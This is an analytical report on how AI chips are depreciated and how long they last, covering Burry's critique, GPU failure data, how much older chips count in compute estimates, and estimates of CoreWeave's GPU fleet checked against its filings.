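Burry's claim also depends on rapid growth in spending. Suppose a company spends the same amount, C, on servers every year for many years. With a six-year life it charges one sixth of C for each of the last six years' purchases, and with a three-year life it charges one third of C for each of the last three, so yearly depreciation is C either way. A life that is too long raises reported profit only while spending is rising, and most when spending rises fastest, as in 2025 and 2026.

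### What Nvidia and Microsoft replied

Nvidia responded to Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts, arguing that its customers depreciate its hardware over four to six years because of how long they have seen it last and how heavily they have used it (National Law Review, *The Useful Lives of GPUs*, 2025, citing CNBC). Nvidia also denied any resemblance to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom (Usvyatsky, *Depreciation of GPUs*, 2025). Burry had actually compared Nvidia with Cisco, a network-equipment maker whose sales depended on the heavy spending of the dot-com boom.

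The depreciation lives that customers choose are weak evidence, because those choices are what Burry disputes. Records of how long customers ran their GPUs would be much stronger evidence. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in longer lives, since its chips look cheaper to a buyer who can spread the cost over six years.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella defended long server lives at the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Microsoft had given much the same reason for lengthening server lives in 2022. If better software lets an old GPU answer more queries per hour, the GPU can be worth running for longer. But the same software may help newer chips just as much, leaving the old GPU as far behind them as before. Nadella's argument is good evidence that a company with plenty of computing work and electricity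 will keep old chips running, but not of what a buyer would pay for them.

### Why two companies can use different lives

Usvyatsky and Cooper both argue that a long useful life isn't fraudulent in itself. Under US accounting rules, useful life depends on each company's plans, so the same chip can have different useful lives at different companies. For example, Usvyatsky says a company that trains models around the clock may wear out its GPUs faster than one that mainly runs finished models. Cooling also matters, because chips that stay within a narrow temperature range tend to fail less often.

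A company that changes a useful life has to correct past accounts only if the original estimate was unreasonable given what it knew at the time, or if it broke the rules. Usvyatsky adds that the company's auditor has to accept any new estimate, so the company needs evidence whether it shortens or lengthens a life.

She does think the companies can fairly be criticized for not revisiting their assumed server lives as their purchases changed. When Amazon and Alphabet lengthened those lives between 2022 and 2024, many of their data centers still consisted mainly of ordinary CPU servers. The companies chose a life for servers as a whole and later applied it to fleets with far more GPUs. She expects companies that assume six-year GPU lives to follow Amazon and shorten them.

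Differences in business model could explain why Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions. Amazon rents chips to customers who may want the latest generation, while Meta can move older chips to its own less demanding work. That explanation works less well for CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave assumes a six-year life and Nebius a four-year life for the same class of hardware, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*.

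The choice of server life matters a lot to CoreWeave. Its technology equipment averaged about $15 billion at cost in 2025. Spreading that over six years gives an annual depreciation charge of $2.5 billion, while four years gives almost $3.8 billion. The extra $1.25 billion would have roughly doubled CoreWeave's 2025 net loss of $1.17 billion. When CoreWeave moved from five years to six in 2023, the effect was only $20 million because the company was still small.

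CoreWeave's customers usually sign initial contracts of one to six years, so a six-year life assumes that CoreWeave will find a second customer for many of its chips. CoreWeave warns investors that its results could suffer if it can't redeploy equipment after a contract ends. Fortune (2025) reported in March that some analysts thought it would be more honest to write the chips off in half the time.

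### Do mistakes come to light?

Cooper argues that companies have an incentive to choose realistic useful lives, because a company that chooses too long a life eventually has to either shorten it and report higher depreciation from then on, or retire the equipment early and report a loss. His example is Amazon, which took a $920 million charge for early retirements and also shortened its useful lives. Cooper doesn't treat the charge as proof that Amazon's earlier estimates were wrong, but it shows that a change of plan can show up in the accounts.

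This argument is sound for the long run but weaker for the next few years. Amazon's changes in 2022 and 2024 raised its pre-tax profit by $6.8 billion in their first years alone, more than seven times the early-retirement charge. A company whose spending keeps rising can also keep reporting higher profits than it would if it assumed a shorter life, even as losses on its oldest equipment start to appear. Cooper himself notes that companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

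The yearly charge depends on the depreciation method as well as the assumed life. US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one with larger charges in the early years. The National Law Review suggests that such a front-loaded method might suit GPUs better, citing a report that by their third year, H100 systems were reselling for less than half the price of new ones.

One common front-loaded method charges a fixed fraction of the remaining book value each year. For a $40,000 chip with a six-year life and a fraction of one third, the charges are about $13,300, $8,900 and $5,900 in years one to three. After three years, the book value is about $11,900, compared with $20,000 under straight-line depreciation. A company could therefore keep the six-year life and still move much of the cost into the early years, as Burry thinks it should.

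### How a chip can lose most of its value without a write-down

Even if market prices for old chips fall well below their book values, US rules often let a company leave the book values unchanged. CoreWeave's annual report describes the two-step test for a write-down. If there are signs that the company may not recover the cost of some equipment, it adds up the future cash it expects the equipment to generate, without discounting later amounts. The company writes the equipment down only if that total is less than the book value, and the new value is then fair value, roughly the price a buyer would pay today.

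The $40,000 chip from the earlier example has a book value of $20,000 three years into its six-year life. Suppose similar chips now sell for $12,000, which means it has lost 70% of its market value. The company expects it to bring in $7,000 a year after running costs for three more years, or $21,000 in total, and then to be worthless. Because $21,000 is more than the book value, the chip passes the test and the company records no loss.

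If the expected cash falls slightly, to $6,500 a year, the total is $19,500. The chip now fails the test, and the company has to write it down to $12,000, a loss of $8,000. A small change in a forecast that outsiders can't see can therefore determine whether the company records a large loss or none.

International rules are stricter in this example because they require companies to discount future cash. At a discount rate of 10%, three yearly payments of $7,000 are worth about $17,400 today. A company under those rules would write the chip down to that amount, even though the chip passes the US test.

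Testing assets in groups makes a write-down even less likely. Suppose the old chip, with a book value of $20,000 and expected cash of $19,500, is grouped with a new one that cost $40,000 and should bring in $60,000. The group passes because its expected cash of $79,500 exceeds its book value of $60,000, although the old chip would fail alone. CoreWeave recorded no material write-downs from 2023 to 2025, even though Fortune reported a sharp fall in rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips during that time. The absence of a charge shows that CoreWeave expected to recover its costs, but its chips could still have lost market value.

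The gap between book value and market price can also arise when the assumed server lives are reasonable. Rajgopal points out that the market for used AI chips is thin, and that specialized equipment can be worth far more to its owner than to anyone else. Meta may profit from the chips it uses to select advertisements even if nobody would pay much for them.

### Three questions about the same chip

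Much of the dispute conflates Rajgopal's three questions, which concern depreciation, spending to keep up with rivals, and the return on the investment. Knowing the correct useful life of a chip is little help in judging its return, as a hypothetical example with two chips shows. Each chip costs $40,000, and its owner depreciates it over six years.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash earned per year, after running costs | $7,500 | $20,000 |
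| Years in use | 6 | 3 |
| Profit reported in the first year | $830 | $13,300 |
| First-year profit using the true life | $830 | $6,700 |
| Total profit over the chip's life | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly return on the money invested | about 3.5% | about 23% |

The accounts for Chip A are right, but the chip is a poor investment for a company that borrows at 9%, as CoreWeave has done. The accounts for Chip B show twice as much first-year profit as they should, and the company has to record a $20,000 loss when it scraps the chip, but Chip B is still by far the better purchase. Evidence that AI chips last only three years would support Burry on depreciation, but it would not show that the companies are wasting money.

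Spending to keep up is a separate matter again. Rajgopal uses a measure from the investor Warren Buffett:

owner earnings = reported profit + depreciation − spending needed to keep the company's competitive position

Suppose a company reports a profit of $30 billion after $20 billion of depreciation, and has to spend $35 billion a year just to keep its place in the market. Its owner earnings, which are profit plus depreciation minus that required spending, are $15 billion. If it shortens its server lives and depreciation rises to $30 billion, reported profit falls to $20 billion, ignoring tax. Owner earnings are still $15 billion, because the extra depreciation is added back. To calculate owner earnings, investors need the $35 billion figure, which companies don't disclose and Buffett admitted he could only estimate.

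### Which claims could evidence settle?

Records of chip failures, retirements and rentals would show whether companies replace GPUs after two or three years, and whether GPUs have shorter working lives than ordinary servers. These facts matter for counting chips because extending the useful life in the accounts doesn't keep chips running longer. A complete answer will take time because the fleets are young. A Blackwell that entered service in 2025 won't reach the end of a six-year life until 2031.

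The same evidence would only partly settle the charge of fraud, which also depends on what managers knew when they chose a useful life and whether the choice was reasonable at the time. Proof that a company planned to replace its GPUs after three years while depreciating them over six, with no allowance for resale value, would be much stronger evidence of fraud than a fall in used-chip prices.

The $176 billion claim is about when costs appear, so testing the hardware can't confirm it without a forecast of spending. A longer life moves depreciation from 2026–2028 into later years, but the company must still charge the full cost of the equipment, minus any resale proceeds. Microsoft similarly said that its July 2026 change to building lives affects only the timing of future depreciation, in a statement quoted by techstock01 in *Microsoft*.

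The timing of depreciation can still affect how much cash a company must pay out. Fortune reports that CoreWeave's loan agreements require larger payments as its depreciation expense rises. Assuming a shorter useful life could therefore leave CoreWeave with less money to buy new chips, even if every chip it already owned kept running.

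## How long do AI chips last, and do old ones still count?

A company's accounts show how many years it spreads a chip's cost over, but not how long the chip keeps running. The operating records of large computing centers are better evidence of how long chips last. Few of the modern AI chips in these records broke down within their first two or three years. How much the older chips that still work matter depends on what an analyst is counting and how fast the fleet is growing.

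### Interrupted jobs and replaced chips

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, 466 events interrupted the work. Meta had planned 47 of them, for instance to update software. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the other 419, or about 246, which gives a yearly rate of:

246 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 10%

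Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, counts a narrower set of 220 faults, which gives an annual rate of 9%, but points out that Meta was counting stopped jobs, not replaced cards. These figures therefore don't show that one GPU in ten breaks each year. The GPUs in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all, and the faulty GPU often works again after a restart. Despite these stoppages, Meta spent more than 90% of the time training effectively.

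A single faulty server can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If the servers in both runs held eight GPUs each, the rate for Llama 3 was 3.8, so the later rate was about 40% lower. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits had fallen to 7.4% of the total, partly because Meta had learned to remove faulty GPUs quickly. An interruption rate therefore depends on how an operator runs its machines as well as on how long the chips last.

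Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, counted actual replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois:

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% range, allowing for chance | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3.0% |

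Delta's staff replaced only one A100 for every 3,700 critical errors, partly because these GPUs can repair some of their own memory. Each has up to 512 spare rows of memory and substitutes one for a failed row at its next reset. The two H100s that staff replaced had memory faults that this process couldn't fix, and the four A100s failed to start up.

The H100's memory had an uncorrectable error about once in every 10 years of running time per GPU, compared with once in 32 years for the A100's. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the H100 having more memory (96 gigabytes against 40) but no more spare rows.

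If the replacement rates stayed constant, about 2% of the A100s and 5% of the H100s would need replacing within six years. But six replacements are a very small sample, and at the top of the H100's range the six-year figure would be 17%. The A100 records cover less than two and a half years, so they can't show whether failures rise in the fifth or sixth year.

Delta's GPUs may have been under less strain than those at an AI company. Liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C, and their average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. But the H100 records cover only the first five months of operation, when weak parts tend to fail. During testing before Delta opened, errors were about ten times as frequent as afterward.

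Faults also take working GPUs out of use for short periods. Delta's servers were available 99.3–99.4% of the time, or about nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. In a simulation of larger systems, Cui and colleagues found that an operator would need 5% more servers than a job requires to keep the job running 99.9% of the time. A company with 105,000 chips might therefore be able to promise a developer only 100,000.

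### Older GPUs at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has records for far more GPUs. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied the 27,756 V100s in Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer from January 2020 to May 2022. They looked for double-bit errors, which a GPU's memory can detect but not correct, and found them in only 112 GPUs, or 0.4%. Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had several.

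Zeoli cites the 0.4% as the result of five and a half years at over 80% utilization. The study covers only 2.4 years, and its power readings suggest that many of the GPUs were idle much of the time. The GPUs fell into three groups that drew about 21, 49 and 76 watts on average, while a V100 typically draws over 100 watts even on light work. The study also doesn't count GPUs that Oak Ridge replaced for other reasons, so the total number of replacements could be well above 11.

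Researchers disagree on whether heavy use wears out GPU memory. Oles and colleagues found that GPUs used more heavily over their lifetimes were more likely to have memory errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) found no strong link between errors and utilization, power or temperature in A100s. It also found that V100s and A100s have similar memory errors, which makes Summit's V100 records more useful as a guide to the A100.

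Titan, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, had a much worse record. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and from this derives a computing hardware loss rate of 30% a year.

That rate looks too high even for Titan. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes a cleaned set of 19,319 GPUs from the machine, of which 3,093 first failed with a double-bit error and another 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the rest of the system. The other 78% had neither failure on record. Even if the average GPU was observed for only three years, the failure rate would be about 7% a year. The 2.8-year average may cover only the GPUs that failed.

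Titan's problems may also have had local causes. GPUs in the top section of its cabinets failed more often than those at the bottom, and earlier research had linked failures to how well heat could escape. The replacements that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer than the originals.

### When cloud companies retire chips

Cloud companies announce when they stop renting out a type of chip. Zeoli gives these dates for three Nvidia GPUs:

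| GPU | Withdrawal | Approximate time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Azure and Google Cloud, dates not given | 7 years |
| V100 | Azure (Microsoft), September 2025 | 8 years |
| P100 | Google Cloud, September 21, 2026 | 10 years |

Zeoli puts the P100 at nine years, but Nvidia launched it in 2016. He argues that hardware failure was not the reason any of these GPUs left the cloud.

These dates tend to overstate how long a typical chip stays in service. They count from the chip's launch, so a V100 that Microsoft installed in 2019 would have been only six years old in 2025. They also count until the company withdraws the last machines on offer, though it may have removed most of the others years earlier. The dates can also understate service life, because a company can stop renting out a chip and keep using it for its own work.

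Company statements also support long lives, though they have the same weakness. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Nvidia's finance chief has said much the same about the A100. Neither company said what fraction of the original chips was still running. The opposing claim, that GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use, has even weaker evidence, because Zeoli traces it to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect.

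Owners have good reasons to leave a rack of chips where it is installed. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is a hall with power, cooling and network connections, and that a rack in such a hall is worth running as long as it brings in more than it costs to keep on. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, also restrict sales of GPU servers. So when a customer's contract ends, the owner usually looks for another customer rather than trying to sell the chips. The new customer will pay no more than it would cost that customer to produce the same computing time.

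### What an old chip earns

Rental prices show whether customers still want older chips. Zeoli gives these for the H100:

| Date | Price per GPU-hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot (short notice) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

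Spot and contract prices aren't directly comparable, but the one-year contract price alone rose by 38% in five months. CoreWeave also reported rising prices for A100s. H100 rental prices rose as the chip aged because customers were short of computing power, so they depend on demand as well as age.

Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli estimates that keeping one running costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data center space, so the A100 still rented for 2.5 to 4 times its running cost. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

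Zeoli estimates that the A100's price has fallen 18% a year. If that continued, the price would drop from $1.30 to $0.40 in about six years, around 2032. An owner might switch the chips off sooner if they started to fail or if it had a better use for the electricity. A glut of computing power would also bring the date forward. But even at its lowest price, in October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract earned more than four times $0.40.

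### How to weigh an old chip against a new one

A chip that still runs and earns money clearly counts as one chip, but its share of a company's computing power depends on the measure. Suppose a company has 100,000 each of the A100, the H100 and the GB200. The weights below compare each chip with an H100:

| Measure | Weight of an A100 | Weight of a GB200 | A100s' share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
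| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| IT power | 0.57 | 1.44 | 19% |
| Rental price | 0.47 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Peak 8-bit operations, including integers | 0.32 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Peak 8-bit operations, floating-point only | 0.16 | 2.5 | 4% |

The power figure for the A100 assumes that a server's power use is proportional to that of its chips, which Nvidia rates at 400 watts for the A100 and 700 for the H100. The rental weights use $1.30 for the A100 and the September spot price for the H100. For the GB200, they use the ratio of long-term prices in August 2025.

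The last two rows differ because the A100 can multiply 8-bit integers quickly but doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of sizes and suit training better. It has to do that work with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed. The V100 is further behind because its AI circuits handle only 16-bit numbers. Its peak speed is about 0.06 times that of an H100.

Customers evidently value the A100 more than its peak speed suggests. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, or 37–57% of the H100's spot price, although it has at most 32% of the H100's peak speed. Many programs can't use the H100's full peak speed, and some customers may not want to rewrite working software for a newer chip. An estimate in H100e therefore probably understates how much everyday work a fleet of A100s can do.

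Memory can matter more than speed. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. It needs nine of Summit's V100s, which have 16 gigabytes each, or four of Delta's A100s, but only two of Delta's H100s. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the model's size, so it fits on one H100 but still needs five V100s. Running the model also takes some memory for working data, and splitting it among more chips makes them spend more time exchanging data.

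Old chips can therefore count for less when capacity is measured by inference than when it is measured by peak computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Peak 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If new chips account for all the growth in both measures, chips more than a year old supply 38% of peak computing power but 22% of the capacity to run agents.

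Software can end a chip's usefulness before its hardware does. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13.0 of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs, without support for the V100's generation. V100s still work with older versions, but their owners gradually lose access to new models and programs that need newer versions. Azure withdrew its V100s a month later.

### When power is scarce

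Keeping an old chip in service means giving up computing power if its electricity could run a better one. Under the power assumption above, a megawatt of A100s provides about 380 H100e, compared with 688 for H100s and 1,211 for GB200s. The 100,000 A100s in the example need about 83 megawatts. The same power could run about 40,000 GB200s, which would provide 100,000 H100e instead of 32,000.

If the company has power to spare, it can buy the GB200s and keep the A100s. If it doesn't, it has to choose between them, and switching to GB200s would triple its computing power for about $2 billion, at $50,000 per GPU. Rents give a rough idea of whether switching would be worth the money. An A100 earned $1.23 to $1.90 per kilowatt of IT power each hour in September 2026, about the same as an H100 at $1.62 to $1.89, so replacing A100s with H100s would make little sense. The GB200 is a better replacement,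 because in August 2025 it earned about three quarters more per kilowatt than an H100.

A shortage of power can therefore lead a company to retire old chips that still work and cover their running costs. A shortage of new chips can lead it to keep old ones longer, because it has nothing better to replace them with. Both shortages make it hard to predict from a chip's age when it will be retired.

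### Old chips and the largest training runs

The largest training runs need many fast chips on one network, so a scattered fleet of A100s may not help a company carry one out. Adding slow chips to a run can even slow it down, because the fast chips have to wait for them.

Whole data centers can fall behind in the same way. Epoch AI finds that the record for the most computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100e, and at that rate the record two years later would be about 1.1 million. Colossus 1 has grown since then, and Anthropic now rents all of it, so a site that is no longer among the largest can still be valuable to a leading developer.

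An analyst studying who can train the most powerful model might leave out the oldest chips. It would be a mistake to leave them out when estimating how many users a company can serve or when counting chips for a treaty inspection.

### How much computing power old chips hold

The world's fleet has grown so quickly that most of its computing power is new. If total computing power grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips, the share held by chips older than n years is last period's total divided by today's:

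share held by chips older than n years = 1 ÷ gⁿ

Epoch AI estimates that total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The more recent 2.6-fold growth gives older chips a larger share:

| Yearly growth | Older than 1 year | Older than 2 years | Older than 3 years | Older than 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% | 0.3% |
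| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Older chips' share of computing power can differ between a single company and the world as a whole. Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold during 2025 and Meta's 2.8-fold, so chips more than a year old made up at most 27% of Google's computing power at the end of the year and 36% of Meta's. Any chips retired during the year would make these shares lower.

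Past generations of Nvidia chips show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips:

| End of year | Volta (V100) | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Volta's share of total computing power fell from a third to a fiftieth in three years, mostly because the total grew twelvefold. The computing power of the Volta chips fell by only about a quarter in Epoch AI's model. An analyst who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that almost all the V100s were out of service.

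Old chips make up more of a fleet by number than by computing power, because new chips are faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the September quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. Zeoli calculates that if the number of GPUs grows by 50% a year and each lasts six years, 39% of them are more than two years old. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips of that age would provide only 15% of it.

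### When a shorter life changes the estimate

The same arithmetic explains why the dispute over five- and six-year server lives matters so much for profits but, for now, so little for estimates of computing power. Compare a three-year life with a six-year one. Let s be the yearly growth factor of spending. Purchases from four to six years ago were s⁻³ times those of the last three years, so under straight-line depreciation:

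depreciation on a three-year life ÷ depreciation on a six-year life = 2 ÷ (1 + s⁻³)

If the chips really left service after three years instead of six, the fleet would lose its older half by age. With g as the growth factor of computing power:

computing power with a three-year life ÷ computing power with a six-year life = 1 ÷ (1 + g⁻³)

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing power | Change in depreciation | Change in computing power |
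|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75-fold | 2.6-fold | +69% | −5% |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | +54% | −11% |
| 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | +14% | −23% |
| none | none | 0% | −50% |

The top row is close to the present situation. Zeoli puts the four largest buyers' capex at about $380 billion in 2025 and their planned capex for 2026 at about $670 billion, roughly 75% more. At that growth rate, depreciating chips over three years instead of six raises depreciation expense by more than two thirds, while scrapping every chip after three years removes only a twentieth of the computing power.

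As growth slows, how long chips last has less effect on depreciation and more on computing power. With no growth, three-year and six-year lives produce the same yearly depreciation, but a company that scraps its chips after three years has half as much computing power as one that keeps them for six. Assumptions about retirement that hardly matter today could therefore become one of the largest sources of error in an estimate.

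That change would take a few years. If growth dropped suddenly from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, chips older than three years would provide 6% of computing power after one year, 13% after two and 30% after three. Growth already shows signs of slowing. Computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

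### How much failures have removed

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed 7% of installed Nvidia computing power, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. It assumed an average GPU life of five years, roughly the geometric mean of two estimates, which were three years based on failures in the Titan supercomputer and nine years based on interruptions to Llama 3's training. It noted that the failures in both sources didn't necessarily destroy the GPU, so actual lifespans are probably longer.

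Delta's replacement rates point to much smaller losses. If a constant fraction f of chips fails each year while the fleet grows by a factor g, the share of all computing power ever installed that failures have removed is:

share lost = f ÷ (f + ln g)

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's installed computing power was growing 2.3-fold a year, which makes ln g about 0.83:

| Yearly failure rate | Share of computing power lost |
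|---|---|
| 0.36% (A100s replaced at Delta) | 0.4% |
| 0.82% (H100s replaced at Delta) | 1.0% |
| 3% (top of the range for Delta's H100s) | 3.5% |
| 30% (*GATE*'s rate, from Titan) | 26% |

A 7% loss would require a failure rate of about 6% a year, seven or eight times the rate at which Delta replaced H100s. The pessimistic estimate of a 27% loss would require a rate close to the one *GATE* takes from Titan, and that rate is hard to reconcile with records from any later machine. Failures may have removed only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power, though Delta is a small sample and its GPUs were young.

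Owners also retire some chips deliberately, but this probably made little difference to the total either. With 2.3-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old would provide only 1.6% of the computing power, so including them would overstate the total by less than 2%, even if all of them had been switched off.

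## How accurate are the estimates?

The best way to test an estimate is to compare it with a number the company has published. Such numbers are rare, and the results so far are mixed. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales came within 2% of the total that Jensen Huang gave, but Epoch's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 79% too high. Among companies that buy their chips, CoreWeave is the best test case because it has published a GPU count as well as its power capacity, revenue and equipment costs.

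### Counting CoreWeave's GPUs from its power

CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs online at the end of 2024, most of them Hoppers, and 360 megawatts of power, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, which summarizes the company's filing to sell shares. A year earlier it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts. Epoch AI uses the difference to work out how much power each new GPU needs:

watts per GPU = (360 − 70) megawatts ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 1,472 watts

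Epoch AI's separate figure of about 1,450 watts, based on the specifications of H100 servers, is 1% lower. This match suggests CoreWeave's megawatts cover only IT equipment. If they also included cooling that added 20%, the result should have been about 1,745 watts.

The same calculation for 2023 gives 1,667 watts, which is misleading because CoreWeave probably also retired old GPUs that year. Its total grew by 36,000 GPUs, but if about half of the 17,000 low-power GPUs from 2022 left service, as Epoch AI assumes, CoreWeave installed about 44,000 new ones.

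For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power capacity each quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity grew by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts, enough for 333,000 more Hoppers or 217,000 more B300s. To estimate the mix, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them outside China. It also assumes that the lag before installation shrank during the year from one quarter to about five weeks. This gives about 247,000 additional GPUs, for a total of 497,000, or 781,000 H100e.

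Epoch AI then checks this count against revenue. It assumes CoreWeave rents out Hoppers at $2 an hour and Blackwells at $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the hours. The estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, 3% less than the actual $5.1 billion.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the assumed prices and hours are also uncertain. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, 98% of revenue came from committed contracts, under which customers generally pay for capacity whether they use it or not. If customers paid for every hour, the same fleet and prices would produce about $6.2 billion, which is a fifth too high. Either a smaller fleet or average prices about 17% lower would restore the match.

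CoreWeave published its GPU counts for the start and end of 2024, so the revenue assumptions can be tested on their own for that year. If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 151,500 GPUs. Rented at $2 an hour for 80% of the time, those GPUs would have earned $2.1 billion, about 12% more than the actual $1.9 billion. CoreWeave may have installed more of the GPUs late in the year, which would explain the gap. This kind of revenue check is probably accurate to within 10–20%.

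Epoch AI's other check uses Stargate Abilene, where it estimates 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate. But this agreement may be a coincidence. GB200s provide about 1,211 H100e per megawatt, so a site equipped with Blackwells, like Abilene, should have many more H100e per megawatt than CoreWeave, half of whose GPUs are Hoppers. Perhaps Abilene had power that its chips were not yet using.

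The power method also gives a reasonable result for 2026. CoreWeave planned to reach about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of the year. If it added capacity steadily and installed only B300s, it had an average of about 732,000 GPUs running in the September quarter. Its revenue for that quarter was $3.66 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). At 2025 prices and utilization, that corresponds to about 774,000 GPUs, or fewer if CoreWeave's prices rose during 2026.

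### Does CoreWeave's spending give the same number?

These checks support a count based on power. They don't test estimates based on capital spending, which use a price per chip rather than watts per chip. CoreWeave's accounts make it possible to test those estimates separately.

At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $9.1 billion of technology equipment at cost. Dividing by $45,000 per GPU gives 203,000 GPUs, 19% below the published 250,000. The actual cost was about $36,600 per GPU. Using a price that matches the GPU generation gives a closer estimate. Epoch AI's 2024 price for an H100 is $28,200, and the rest of the server adds about 38%, for a total of $38,900. That gives 235,000 GPUs, 6% below the published count, although the price leaves out networking.

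An outside estimate made at the time was much further off. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* estimated that the complete systems had cost around $15 billion, or $60,000 per GPU, but all of CoreWeave's property and equipment had cost only $12.9 billion. An analyst using that price per GPU would have counted 152,000 GPUs.

For 2025, the result depends on which figure the analyst starts from:

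| Starting figure | Amount | GPUs at $45,000 each | Difference from power-based count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $10.3 billion | 229,000 | −7% |
| Growth in technology equipment | $11.8 billion | 261,000 | +6% |
| Growth in all property and equipment | $21.1 billion | 468,000 | +89% |

The growth in technology equipment is the best of these figures, and it supports the power-based count. The cash figure also comes close, but only because it includes spending on data centers and unfinished projects, which roughly offsets the equipment it leaves out because CoreWeave hadn't yet paid for it. Accrued purchases rose from $0.1 billion to $5.2 billion during the year.

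Using the total for all property overstates the number of chips in service, because much of that property isn't working equipment. Fortune (2026) puts CoreWeave's property and equipment at $46.7 billion in mid-2026 and describes it as mostly GPUs. Dividing that by $45,000 per chip would give more than a million chips, but technology equipment in service made up only 62% of the gross total at the end of 2025.

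The number of chips CoreWeave owned but hadn't yet put into service is much less certain. Epoch AI's total of 520,000 GPUs owned at the end of 2025 implies that about 23,000 were waiting for power. Epoch AI's text also gives a figure of 79,000, but that is roughly what CoreWeave would have needed for the whole next quarter. CoreWeave had $9.4 billion of construction in progress, enough to cover up to 208,000 GPUs. Some of that money certainly went to data-center equipment, but Epoch AI's range of 507,000 to 534,000 GPUs owned still looks too narrow.

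CoreWeave is also an easy case because nearly all its equipment serves AI, so an analyst doesn't have to guess what share of its servers contain accelerators. That guess is a major source of error for Meta or Microsoft, and an analyst can't use CoreWeave's accounts to test it.

### Oracle, xAI and Meta

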